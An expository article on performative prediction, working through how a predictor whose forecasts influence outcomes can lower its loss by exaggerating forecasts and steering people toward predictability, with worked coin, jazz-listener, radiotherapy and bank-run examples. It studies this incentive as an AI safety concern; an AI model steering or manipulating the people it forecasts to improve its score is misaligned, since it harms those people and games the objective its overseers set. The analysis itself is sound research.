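# Do predictors that influence outcomes push them toward predictability?

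## Prediction when the forecast changes the outcome

Performative prediction is prediction in which the forecast itself changes the outcome. An economic forecast with enough authority affects the economy, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the subject, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that this effect made accurate economic forecasting impossible. Machine learning researchers took up the problem late. Textbooks in the field assumed that the data stay the same whatever model someone fits to them, and there was no general framework for cases where the data change until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced one in *Performative Prediction*.

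The framework matters for any predictor, meaning a system that its makers train or select for accurate forecasts. Such a system can improve its record by forecasting better or, if its outputs affect what people choose or like, by making those people easier to forecast. Most of the concern about this has been about recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, but writing assistants and chatbots now raise it too.

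### Loss and irreducible uncertainty

A forecast here is a probability p that an event will occur. The outcome y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A loss measures how wrong the forecast was, and predictors are trained to make it small. The squared loss, also called the Brier score, is (p − y)². The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

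Suppose the forecast is a 70% chance of rain. If it rains, the squared loss is 0.3² = 0.09 and the log loss (with natural logarithms) is about 0.36. If it stays dry, the losses are 0.49 and about 1.20. The two measures differ mainly on confident mistakes, because squared loss cannot exceed 1 and log loss has no maximum. A 99% forecast of rain on a dry day has a squared loss of 0.98 and a log loss of about 4.6.

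Both are strictly proper, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses the term. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% expects a lower loss from saying 70% than from exaggerating or hedging. This guarantee assumes that the event's true probability is the same whatever the forecast, so it no longer applies if the forecast changes that probability.

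Even a perfect forecaster has a loss above zero. For a fair coin the right forecast is 50%, and the squared loss is then 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time the right forecast is 90%. Nine times in ten the loss is 0.01, one time in ten it is 0.81, and the average is 0.09. Neither forecaster has made a mistake; the second simply has an easier coin. In general, if the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected squared loss is

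(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the forecast error, which is zero when the forecast p equals the true probability q. The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible uncertainty, the expected loss that remains even with a perfect forecast of q. It is largest, at 0.25, when q is one half, and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. The log loss splits the same way, with irreducible parts of about 0.69 for the fair coin and 0.33 for the 90% coin.

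Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that how much uncertainty remains depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who films the toss in slow motion might call a fair coin correctly most of the time. So "irreducible" always means irreducible given what the predictor can observe. A forecaster could lower the loss by buying a better camera, which leaves the coin unchanged, or by bending the coin, which changes it.

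### Forecasts with effects

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give everyday examples of a self-fulfilling forecast and a self-defeating one. In the first, a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. In the second, a navigation service predicts that a road will be empty, so drivers switch to it and it fills up. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) imagine a crowd leaving a concert, all following the same advice down one small cross-country road.

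People often make forecasts in order to change the outcome. Some American school districts estimate which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that teachers can help them, and everyone involved hopes the forecasts will turn out wrong. Forecasts can also change outcomes without anyone intending it. Perdomo and colleagues point out that when a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a favourable forecast leads to a loan that keeps the applicant solvent.

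Perdomo and colleagues represent all of this with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ is a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its forecasts, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once that model is in use. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. Under this map, a given model always produces the same distribution, whatever was in use before it. This suits coins and perhaps roads, but it is less accurate for a person whose tastes drift over months of use. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss extensions in which the distribution also depends on the environment's history.

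### Optimal and stable predictors

Write Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of model θ on data from a distribution D. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the outcomes that arise once it is in use:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The model both makes the forecasts and influences the outcomes. This leads to two standards for a good predictor, and a predictor can meet one without meeting the other.

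A model o is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models, each judged on the outcomes that it would itself bring about:

Risk(o, D(o)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every available θ.

A model s is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes that s brings about, with those outcomes held fixed:

Risk(s, D(s)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(s)) for every available θ.

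The definitions of stability and optimality differ only in the distribution on the right-hand side. To check stability, an engineer can deploy the model, collect the resulting data and see whether any rival fits them better. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking optimality is much harder because it requires knowing what would have happened under models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because no rival fits the resulting data better, though a model with a lower loss when deployed may exist.

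Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias responds to the forecast. In a version with numbers chosen for simplicity, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when left alone, and every percentage point by which the published forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the true chance of heads. A model trained on old tosses forecasts 70%, and publishing that forecast raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining on the new tosses gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and with further retraining the forecast and the true chance converge at 75%. The resulting model is stable and its forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it equals the true probability after it is announced, but the model is not optimal.

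| Forecast of heads | True chance once published | Forecast error | Irreducible uncertainty | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (trained on old tosses) | 74% | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points. This adds 0.0044 to its forecast error, but it also pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty, which lowers the irreducible uncertainty by about twice as much.

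The gain is small here because the coin responds weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss function is suitably curved and the distribution changes only gradually with the model. Without such conditions, they can be very far apart. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs an event whose true probability follows the forecast almost exactly but is always one percentage point closer to 50%. A forecast of 0 produces an event with a 1% chance, and a forecast of 1 produces an event with a 99% chance. A predictor that switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% can be made as close to stable as one likes, and its forecasts match the outcomes on average. Its squared loss is about 0.25, the highest possible for this event. Forecasting 0 or 1 reduces the loss to 0.01. All of these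 forecasts miss the true probability by about one percentage point, so almost all of the difference in loss comes from how uncertain each forecast makes the event.

The standard a real system approaches depends on how people train it. Repeated retraining on fresh data, the usual remedy when a model's accuracy slips, leads to stable models under the conditions that Perdomo and colleagues set out. In the coin example, retraining stops at 75% and does not reach 83.3%, because each round treats the latest tosses as if the forecast had not affected them.

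### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner rewrite the performative risk so that the two routes to a low loss stand side by side. Let φ be the model in use today, and θ the one that might replace it. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

This holds because the added term cancels. The part outside the brackets is the loss the new model would have on today's outcomes. Making it small is learning, which machine learning has always studied. For example, a platform learns what its users already like. The part in brackets is the change in the new model's loss when deploying it changes the outcomes. Making this part small, or better still negative, is steering. A platform steers when it moves its users' consumption towards something its model predicts well.

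In the coin example, the two can work in opposite directions. The stable model has a loss of 0.1875. On the tosses it brings about, the optimal model's forecast of 83.3% has a higher loss, 0.1944, so anyone who compared the two models on existing data would keep the stable one. But publishing the new forecast changes the coin's bias, and the steering term of −0.0111 lowers the loss to 0.1833.

Steering covers more than making outcomes predictable. Of the 0.0111 gained, about 0.0086 comes from lower irreducible uncertainty, and the remaining 0.0025 comes from the coin moving towards the forecast, which makes the forecast less wrong. The phrase "predictability-seeking incentive" refers to the first amount, the accuracy a predictor gains by making outcomes less uncertain. Steering can also work against the predictor. When drivers crowd onto the road forecast to be empty, the bracketed term is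 positive, and a model that looked excellent on yesterday's traffic does badly on today's. If a predictor has little influence over its subjects, the term is close to zero whatever the model does.

### A claim in three parts

The suspicion that predictors will push people towards predictability developed in writing about AI safety. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) warned that an AI built only to answer questions might determine an outcome by predicting it. Stuart Russell asserted in *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, that social media algorithms already make their users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, devised tests of whether learning algorithms exploit this kind of influence.

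People often state the suspicion as a single claim, but it has three parts, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The incentive exists when some change in the outcomes, within the predictor's reach, would lower its loss. Given a distribution map and a loss function, we can calculate whether it exists, as with the coin. For a real platform, the map is hard to know because it describes how people would respond to forecasts or recommendations that nobody has yet tried on them.

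A system can act on the incentive without wanting or planning to, if training favours outputs because they lead to outcomes that are easier to predict. Whether training does this depends on which consequences it counts. A myopic learner, trained only on its immediate loss or reward, may ignore an opportunity that a learner trained differently would exploit. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would come to adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if it actually does. The retrained coin forecaster's incentive to exaggerate is present but never pursued.

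Showing that a predictor has changed people requires evidence from people, preferably a comparison between those who used a system and similar people who did not. The change could be of two kinds. Someone may become more predictable as an individual, for example by watching only chess videos after previously watching many kinds. Or people's choices, tastes or writing may become more alike, which is called homogenization. A population in which each person has settled into a different narrow habit is highly predictable but not homogeneous.

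If people have become more predictable, it doesn't follow that a system made them so in order to score better. Retraining moved the coin from a 70% chance of heads to 75%, and its irreducible uncertainty fell from 0.21 to 0.1875, even though the procedure never gave any model credit for changing the coin.

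## Why a lower loss can come from less uncertain outcomes

In the coin example, an exaggerated forecast had a lower loss than an accurate one. How much a predictor can gain this way depends on how strongly people respond to its forecasts. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) works this out for the simple case of a yes/no outcome with squared loss, where the true probability changes linearly with the forecast.

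### A straight-line response

Suppose a music service forecasts the chance that a listener will choose jazz this evening, and displays jazz more prominently when the forecast is higher. Call the forecast f. Call the listener's baseline b, meaning the chance of choosing jazz if forecasts had no influence. The true probability q is then a weighted average of the two:

q = αf + (1 − α)b.

The weight α measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. At α = 0 the listener ignores the service, and as α approaches 1 the forecast almost entirely determines the outcome. At α = 0.25, raising the forecast by four percentage points raises the true chance by one point. The coin follows the same formula, with α = 0.2 and a baseline of 75%, which is where retraining stopped.

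The expected loss still has two parts:

(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

In ordinary forecasting, the forecaster cannot change the second part of the loss, the irreducible uncertainty. Here q depends on f, so the forecast affects both parts.

Suppose the baseline is 70% and α = 0.25. If the service forecasts 70%, the true chance stays at 70%, so the forecast has no error and the loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. We call this self-consistent forecast the honest forecast. If the service instead forecasts 71%, the true chance rises to 70.25%. The forecast is now off by 0.75 percentage points, which adds 0.00006 to the loss. But the irreducible uncertainty falls by 0.00101, about eighteen times as much, so the total loss is lower.

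The trade works because the error is squared. Doubling a small exaggeration quadruples its cost but only about doubles the uncertainty it removes. If the forecast exceeds the baseline by d, the net saving in this example is

0.1d − 0.5d².

A small enough first step away from the honest forecast therefore always lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at d = 0.1, a forecast of 80%, which raises the true chance to 72.5%. The forecast error is then 0.0056 and the irreducible uncertainty is 0.1994, for a loss of 0.205. At a forecast of 90%, the loss is back to 0.21, the same as for the honest forecast.

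For any baseline and any α below one half, Tsoy and colleagues find that the loss is lowest when

f − ½ = (b − ½) × (1 − α)/(1 − 2α),

unless this would put the forecast below 0% or above 100%, in which case the nearer limit is best. The fraction on the right is greater than one whenever α is positive, so the best forecast exaggerates whichever way the listener already leans. The table applies their results to a baseline of 70%, for which the honest forecast has a loss of 0.21.

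| Strength α | Best forecast | Resulting true chance | Loss | Saving over the honest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 0.2099 | 0.05% |
| 0.10 | 72.5% | 70.3% | 0.2095 | 0.24% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 72.5% | 0.2050 | 2.4% |
| 0.375 | 100% | 81.3% | 0.1875 | 10.7% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 85% | 0.1500 | 28.6% |

When α is 0.5 or more, the best forecast is 0% or 100% for every baseline except exactly 50%. Plotted against the forecast, the loss is a U-shaped curve when α is below 0.5, and the best forecast is at its lowest point. When α is above 0.5, the curve is an upside-down U, so its lowest point is at one end. If the baseline is further from 50%, the best forecast reaches 0% or 100% at a smaller α, because the bottom of the U moves past the end of the range while α is still below 0.5. This happens at α = 0.375 for a baseline of 70% and at about 0.17 for a baseline of 90%.

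If α is below one half, the best forecast for a listener who is evenly split between jazz and everything else is 50%, and exaggerating in either direction increases the loss. A predictor with such weak influence can therefore lower its loss by strengthening leanings that people already have, but not by creating a leaning where there is none.

### When people do the opposite

Some forecasts push outcomes away from themselves, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app expects to be clear. Tsoy and colleagues represent this with a negative α. In ordinary probabilities their formula becomes

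q = |α|(1 − f) + (1 − |α|)b,

so the forecast's opposite now pulls on the outcome.

Suppose an app forecasts the chance that road A will be less busy than road B. The baseline is 70% and α is −0.25. If the app ignores its own influence and announces 70%, more drivers choose road A and the true chance falls to 60%. The loss is 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. A forecast of 62% is self-consistent and has a loss of 0.2356. Announcing 60% gives the lowest possible loss, 0.235, and the true chance is then 62.5%. Understating road A's advantage sends fewer drivers there, so the road keeps slightly more of its advantage and the outcome is slightly easier to predict.

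The incentive again favours an outcome further from fifty-fifty than the self-consistent forecast would produce. Yet the loss-minimizing app disturbs the traffic less than the naive one, moving the true chance by 7.5 points instead of 10. Tsoy and colleagues prove that, in their one-period model, when people react against forecasts, taking the reaction into account reduces both the error and the disturbance. Their longer-run results for traffic are mixed. If drivers have time to adapt to each forecast, the two roads end up more evenly used than without an app. If the app updates faster than drivers adapt and its influence is strong, traffic swings back and forth between the roads.

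### Steering that helps, and steering that harms

Steering is not necessarily harmful. In another of their examples, a company estimates how often its drug cures a disease. Patients who expect a drug to work do somewhat better on it (the placebo effect), so α is positive. With the numbers used above, the drug cures 70% of patients, the company's loss is lowest if it announces 80%, and 72.5% of patients then recover. This exaggeration may make it harder to tell which drug on the market is best, but it also leads to 2.5 more recoveries per hundred patients.

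Patients benefit here only because the drug already cures more than half of them. For a drug that cures 30%, the formula gives a best forecast of 20%, which discourages patients, and only 27.5% of them recover. The loss falls by the same 0.005. Squared loss is equally low for a certain cure and a certain failure if both are forecast correctly, so whether steering helps patients depends on whether their initial chance of recovery is above or below 50%.

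*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients unnecessary radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only patients with good prospects. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, so the model predicts poor survival for patients who have them, and the hospital stops treating those patients even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. They then die sooner than they would have with treatment, which makes the model appear to have been right.

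Suppose that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived six months when the hospital treated them, and that 20% survive without treatment. If the model still forecasts 40%, its loss on these patients falls from 0.24 to 0.20 after treatment stops. Retraining it on the new outcomes would lower its forecast to 20% and its loss to 0.16. An engineer who monitors only accuracy would see both drops in loss as progress.

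Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure accuracy by discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who won't. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, they find harmful policies that leave discrimination unchanged or improve it, sometimes considerably. A helpful policy can also lower discrimination. If doctors give an effective drug to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, those patients' risk moves closer to everyone else's, and the model's discrimination falls.

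They also prove that a model whose forecasts match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it cannot have changed those outcomes, so it was no use for deciding on treatment. Similarly, the honest 70% forecast for the jazz listener is correct before and after the service announces it, and leaves the listener exactly as likely to choose jazz as before.

### How strong is the pressure?

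One could accept all of this and still reply that the effect is too small to matter. Below the point at which the best forecast reaches 0% or 100%, and for positive α, the saving over the honest forecast is

(b − ½)² × α²/(1 − 2α).

Because α is squared, halving a weak influence cuts the saving to about a quarter. At α = 0.05 and a baseline of 70%, the saving is 0.0001, or about 0.05% of the loss. A company that tried the honest forecaster and the exaggerating one on separate groups of users would need about 23 million forecasts in each group before the expected difference reached twice its standard error. At α = 0.25, it would need about 17,000. A service that makes billions of forecasts could detect the smaller difference, but a hospital would make too few.

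So the reply is right about predictors with little influence, but whether it covers the systems people worry about depends on α, which Tsoy and colleagues do not estimate for any real system. The closest thing to a measurement comes from work on performative power, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's term for how much, on average, a firm's choices can change what its users do. Under suitable conditions, the gain from steering is at most a constant multiple of this power, and a firm with no power can gain only by learning. In a simple economic model, two firms offering interchangeable services have no such power because users can leave, while a firm that can tailor its forecasts to each user has more.

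Some firms have a lot of influence over what people choose. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomized experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange search results. Consistently moving the top result down the page changed its traffic by as much as 66%. This makes it hard to assume that such influence is always tiny, although clicks on search results are very different from lasting tastes, and 66% is not an estimate of α.

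### Scoring the forecast before people respond

A second reason for doubt is that the calculations so far assume people respond to a forecast before the predictor is scored on what they do. That assumption fits a drug maker that updates its estimate only after a slow clinical trial. But a service that updates its forecasts every few minutes may score each forecast on behaviour that the forecast has not yet had time to affect.

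If only one period counts, the service gains nothing by steering. The uncertainty in the outcome is already fixed when the service issues its forecast, so any exaggeration only adds error. Tsoy and colleagues confirm that the best forecast is then the honest one, though it may still influence what people do next.

The incentive returns when a second period also counts. With the baseline still at 70%, α at 0.25, and a loss in the second period counting 0.9 times as much as a loss in the first, the formula for this case gives a first forecast of 74.8%. The true chance in the first period is still 70%, so the error adds 0.0023 to that period's loss. But the forecast also raises the second period's true chance to 71.2%. The predictor then forecasts 71.2%, and the less uncertain outcome reduces its loss by 0.0044 after discounting, which is more than the first forecast's error added.

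If the periods continue indefinitely, the forecast stays exaggerated. Suppose each period's baseline returns to 70%. If the next period counts half as much as the present one, the forecast settles at 74%. At a weight of 0.9 it settles at 78.6%, and as the weight approaches one it approaches 80%, the same forecast as when the predictor is scored after people respond. A delay in people's response therefore protects them only to the extent that the predictor's training ignores the future. A myopic learner ignores it by design, but a training procedure that looks myopic may not be, and one that isn't may not find the strategy of exaggerating.

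The loss can fall further when people form habits. The calculation above assumed that people return to their old baseline after every forecast. Tsoy and colleagues also allow for inertia, in which part of today's behaviour carries over into tomorrow's baseline. Suppose influence is weak (α = 0.1) and forecasts are scored after people respond. Each new baseline is a weighted average of the listener's current chance of choosing jazz (80%) and the original baseline of 70% (20%), and each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Without inertia, the best forecast was 72.5% and the loss fell by 0.24%. With inertia, the forecast eventually settles at 85.8%, the true chance at 75.7%, and the loss at 0.1945, a fall of 7.4%.

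The reduction in loss is about thirty times larger, although each forecast has no more direct influence than before. In the first period, the loss-minimizing predictor does slightly worse than an honest one, with a loss of 0.2139 against 0.21, and its advantage appears later as the habit builds. So a small α is reassuring about one-off forecasts, such as an estimate of whether a pupil will pass an exam, but much less reassuring about a service that someone uses every day for years.

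### Calibration does not rule out a better outcome

The calculations so far assume a baseline that limits how far a forecast can move the outcome. Perdomo studies forecasts that face almost no such limit, and reaches a conclusion less comfortable for defenders of honest forecasting.

A predictor is calibrated if events it forecasts at 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast. Multicalibration also requires this within many groups of people. Economists after Morgenstern proved that self-consistent forecasts exist if outcomes respond smoothly to the forecast, but gave no practical way to find them. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can efficiently find approximately multicalibrated forecasts, even when people respond abruptly or move away from whatever it predicts. For yes/no outcomes and squared loss, such forecasts are also performatively stable if the groups and comparisons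 they must satisfy are chosen suitably.

These forecasts can still be almost useless. The predictor in the previous section switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50%, and its loss is about 0.25 when it could have been 0.01. The true chance of the event is one percentage point above any forecast up to and including 50%, and one point below any higher forecast, so the predictor is too low half the time and too high the other half. Because the two forecasts are almost identical, these errors cancel in any test that varies smoothly with the forecast, and the predictor is practically calibrated by that standard.

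In the jazz listener example's terms, this event has an α close to 1. It has no tendency of its own toward any outcome, so the forecast almost entirely determines what happens, and the predictor that merely matches outcomes misses nearly all the accuracy it could have had. Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasting is not enough in such settings, and that a good predictor of social events has to steer them.

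This is correct as a statement about loss, but using it as advice requires a further premise about where to steer, because the forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same loss. If the event is a pupil's graduation, a forecast of 0 leaves 99% of pupils without a diploma, while a forecast of 1 leaves 1% without one. Perdomo limits the argument to accuracy and points out that designers can choose a different loss, such as one that falls whenever the desired outcome happens. A predictor with that loss would still steer, but towards an outcome that someone had chosen. The radiotherapy case illustrates the risk of letting accuracy determine the outcome instead.

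### Predictable people need not be alike

A small example shows why a predictor that benefits from predictable people doesn't necessarily benefit from people who are similar to each other.

Suppose half of a service's listeners choose jazz 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. If the predictor can tell the two groups apart, it forecasts 90% for one and 10% for the other, and its loss is 0.09. If it can't, it has to forecast 50% for everyone, and its loss is 0.25. Suppose instead every listener chooses jazz 70% of the time. The loss is then 0.21 whether or not the predictor can tell listeners apart.

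The divided population is therefore either the easiest of these to predict or the hardest, depending on whether the predictor can tell people apart. In general, if it can't, its uncertainty is the average uncertainty about each person plus the variance of the probabilities across people. In the divided population, that is 0.09 plus 0.16, or 0.25. Personal data remove the 0.16 without changing the probability of the outcome for anyone.

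Suppose the service has influence in the straight-line model, with α = 0.25, and the predictor can tell the groups apart. Its best forecasts are 100% for the jazz lovers and 0% for the others. The true chances move to 92.5% and 7.5%, and the loss falls from 0.09 to 0.075. The listeners become more predictable and less alike, as the gap between the groups grows from 80 points to 85.

If the predictor can't tell the two groups apart, its best forecast is 50% for everyone. Both groups respond to this forecast, so the jazz lovers fall to 80% and the others rise to 20%. The gap between them has shrunk to 60 points, which is homogenization by any ordinary measure, but the loss is still 0.25. The loss depends only on the average chance across all listeners, which is still 50%.

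With stronger influence, people can become both more alike and easier to predict. At α = 0.6, a predictor that can't tell the groups apart does best by forecasting 100% for everyone (or, equally, 0%). A 100% forecast raises the jazz lovers to 96% and the others to 64%, and the loss falls to 0.20. Even so, the accuracy comes from moving the average away from 50%. The groups become similar because the same strong forecast influences both.

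A finding of homogenization or of growing diversity therefore doesn't show whether a predictability-seeking incentive was at work. A personalized recommender that acted on the incentive might well make its users less alike.

### What the straight line leaves out

Several of these results depend on using squared loss. Many machine learning systems use the log loss, which has no upper limit. With a 70% baseline and α = 0.25, the log loss is lowest at a forecast of about 77%, compared with 80% for squared loss. The difference is larger at α = 0.5, where squared loss is lowest at 100% and the log loss at about 90%. Forecasting certainty is never best under the log loss if the event might still fail to happen, because the expected loss would be infinite. A predictor minimizing the log loss still has an incentive to exaggerate, but its best forecast no longer jumps to an extreme.

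The outcome in the model is also yes or no, so changing its probability changes how uncertain it is, unless the change is between two values that add up to 100%, such as 30% and 70%. For quantities such as hours or votes, the average can move while the uncertainty stays the same. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives the example of an election in which the forecast shifts the expected margin of victory, perhaps because people stay at home when they expect a landslide, but leaves the random variation around it unchanged. A forecaster of that election might still gain by moving the margin closer to the forecast, but cannot reduce the random variation.

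In another of their examples, the forecast changes only the spread of outcomes. Suppose people watch ten hours of television a week on average, and the standard deviation of their viewing is always half the announced forecast. Announcing ten hours gives a standard deviation of five hours and an expected squared error of 25. Announcing eight hours is wrong by two on average, but it narrows the standard deviation to four, so the expected squared error falls to 4 + 16 = 20. The forecaster does better by understating the average, but retraining would never lead it to do so, because the average stays at ten hours whatever the forecast. The example is artificial, but it shows that the incentive to make outcomes more predictable depends on whether forecasts can affect their spread, which one would have to check case by case.

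Real responses may not follow a straight line either. Tsoy and colleagues defend their straight line as an approximation that should hold when influence is weak, since any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. This argument fails for decisions with a cut-off, where the response jumps. Perdomo mentions schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and a pupil has a 58% chance of graduating without help and a 75% chance with it. Any forecast below 60% leads to help and a true chance of 75%, and any other forecast leaves the chance at 58%, so no forecast is self-consistent. The loss is lowest just under the threshold, where a slightly higher forecast would mean the pupil gets no help. Curved responses can also have several self-consistent forecasts, so even a predictor that never exaggerates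 can select among outcomes.

The formulas assume that the baseline and the strength of people's response are known. If the baseline has to be estimated from a small sample, the exaggeration also magnifies the sampling error, by a factor of 1.5 at α = 0.25. Tsoy and colleagues find that with few observations, a forecaster who ignores the response can do better than one who tries to exploit it. More data removes this disadvantage. In one of their simulations, an algorithm that was not given α forecast 0% or 100% at random for four rounds, estimated the response from the results, and soon settled close to the theoretical optimum. Miller and colleagues use a similar two-stage method, first deploying random models to learn the response and then choosing the best forecast for it. In a simulation of bank lending with weak influence, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while a method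 that searched by trial and error had not finished after a million.

Those simulations favour the predictor because the response has a simple form and the algorithm can experiment freely. Outside them, each trial also changes the people it is meant to measure. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that learns from a sample and is then used across a whole population. In one example, a job centre in Bavaria uses a model to assign training to people at high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and the model might later be used across Germany. The paper proves limits on how much worse such a model can do in the population than in the sample, but these guarantees weaken as more people respond to the forecasts. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the forecasts and the wider population defies them. A predictor that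 had learned from the sample to exaggerate its forecasts would then have a higher loss across Germany than one that had not learned to steer outcomes.

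## Forecasts that sway a crowd or a decision-maker

Most of the calculations so far use squared loss, which leaves open whether a different way of scoring forecasts would remove the incentive. Statisticians and economists have long studied how to reward experts so that they report what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) extends this work to human or AI experts whose forecasts affect the outcome. This literature uses scores, which an expert tries to raise, instead of losses.

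### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecast p a score S(p, y) once the outcome y is known. In the standard definition, set out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. Squared loss and log loss are both strictly proper. The log score is the log loss with its sign reversed. For a yes/no event, the quadratic score is one minus twice the squared loss, so it ranks forecasts as squared loss does.

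Under any strictly proper scoring rule, honest forecasts of some events score higher than honest forecasts of others. For example, a forecast of 70% has a quadratic score of 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. Its expected score is the average of the two, weighted by the true probability, so plotted against that probability it is a straight line from 0.02 to 0.82. Every other forecast has its own straight line. Because the rule is strictly proper, the honest forecast has the highest line at the true probability. The honest expert's expected score therefore follows the upper edge of all these lines, which is convex, meaning that it bends upwards.

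For the quadratic score, this curve is q² + (1 − q)², which rises from 0.5 at a true probability of 50% to 1 at 0% or 100%. The curve for another rule may be lopsided, with a guaranteed success scoring more than a guaranteed failure, but a convex curve is always highest at 0% or 100%. The same reasoning applies to events with many outcomes, where the honest score for a blend of two different distributions is lower than the average of their honest scores.

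Gneiting and Raftery's central theorem is that a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when an honest expert's expected score, plotted against the event's probability, forms a strictly convex curve. If honest experts had the same expected score for every event, the curve would be flat and therefore not strictly convex. So any rule that strictly rewards honesty also gives higher expected scores for predictable events. This does no harm in weather forecasting, because the expert can't make the weather easier to predict.

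### A forecast that can start a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these three forecasts are self-consistent. The scores below use this function and the quadratic rule.

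An honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. A forecast of 90% has the same score, and a forecast of 60% has 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Now suppose the newspaper announces that a run is certain. The true probability becomes

1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946.

A forecast of 100% has the highest expected score. It scores 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892.

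| Announced chance of a run | True chance once published | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The best reassuring forecast, about 3%, scores only 0.048 less than announcing certain disaster and would make a run less than a tenth as likely. Announcing disaster scores higher only because readers react slightly more to exaggerated alarm than to exaggerated calm, not because the quadratic rule itself favours runs. Raising the forecast from 90% to 100% adds 4.6 points to the chance of a run, while lowering it from 10% to 0% removes 1.9. The log score also favours alarm, with a best forecast of about 97%, at which the true chance of a run is about 94%.

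Requiring a self-consistent forecast would not necessarily save the bank. In an appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when several self-consistent forecasts exist, the highest-scoring ones are always at the extremes, which for a yes/no event means the highest or lowest self-consistent probability. Here the two tie, and a slightly lopsided scoring rule could favor either one.

### How far the best forecast strays

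In the bank example the best forecast overstates the danger by 5.4 points. More generally, let G be the curve of honest scores, G′ its slope and G″ its curvature. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the functions are smooth, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

The left-hand side is the gap between the forecast and the true probability. On the right, f′ measures how strongly the outcome responds to a small change in the forecast, G′ measures how much the score rises as the event becomes more predictable, and G″ measures how heavily the rule penalizes a misstatement.

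The forecast is accurate only if the right-hand side is zero. This happens only if small changes around that forecast don't affect the outcome, or if the curve of honest scores is flat there, as the quadratic curve is at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the probability of either happening is zero if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. In this sense, the best forecast is almost never self-consistent. The theorem does not cover forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, which can be both best and self-consistent.

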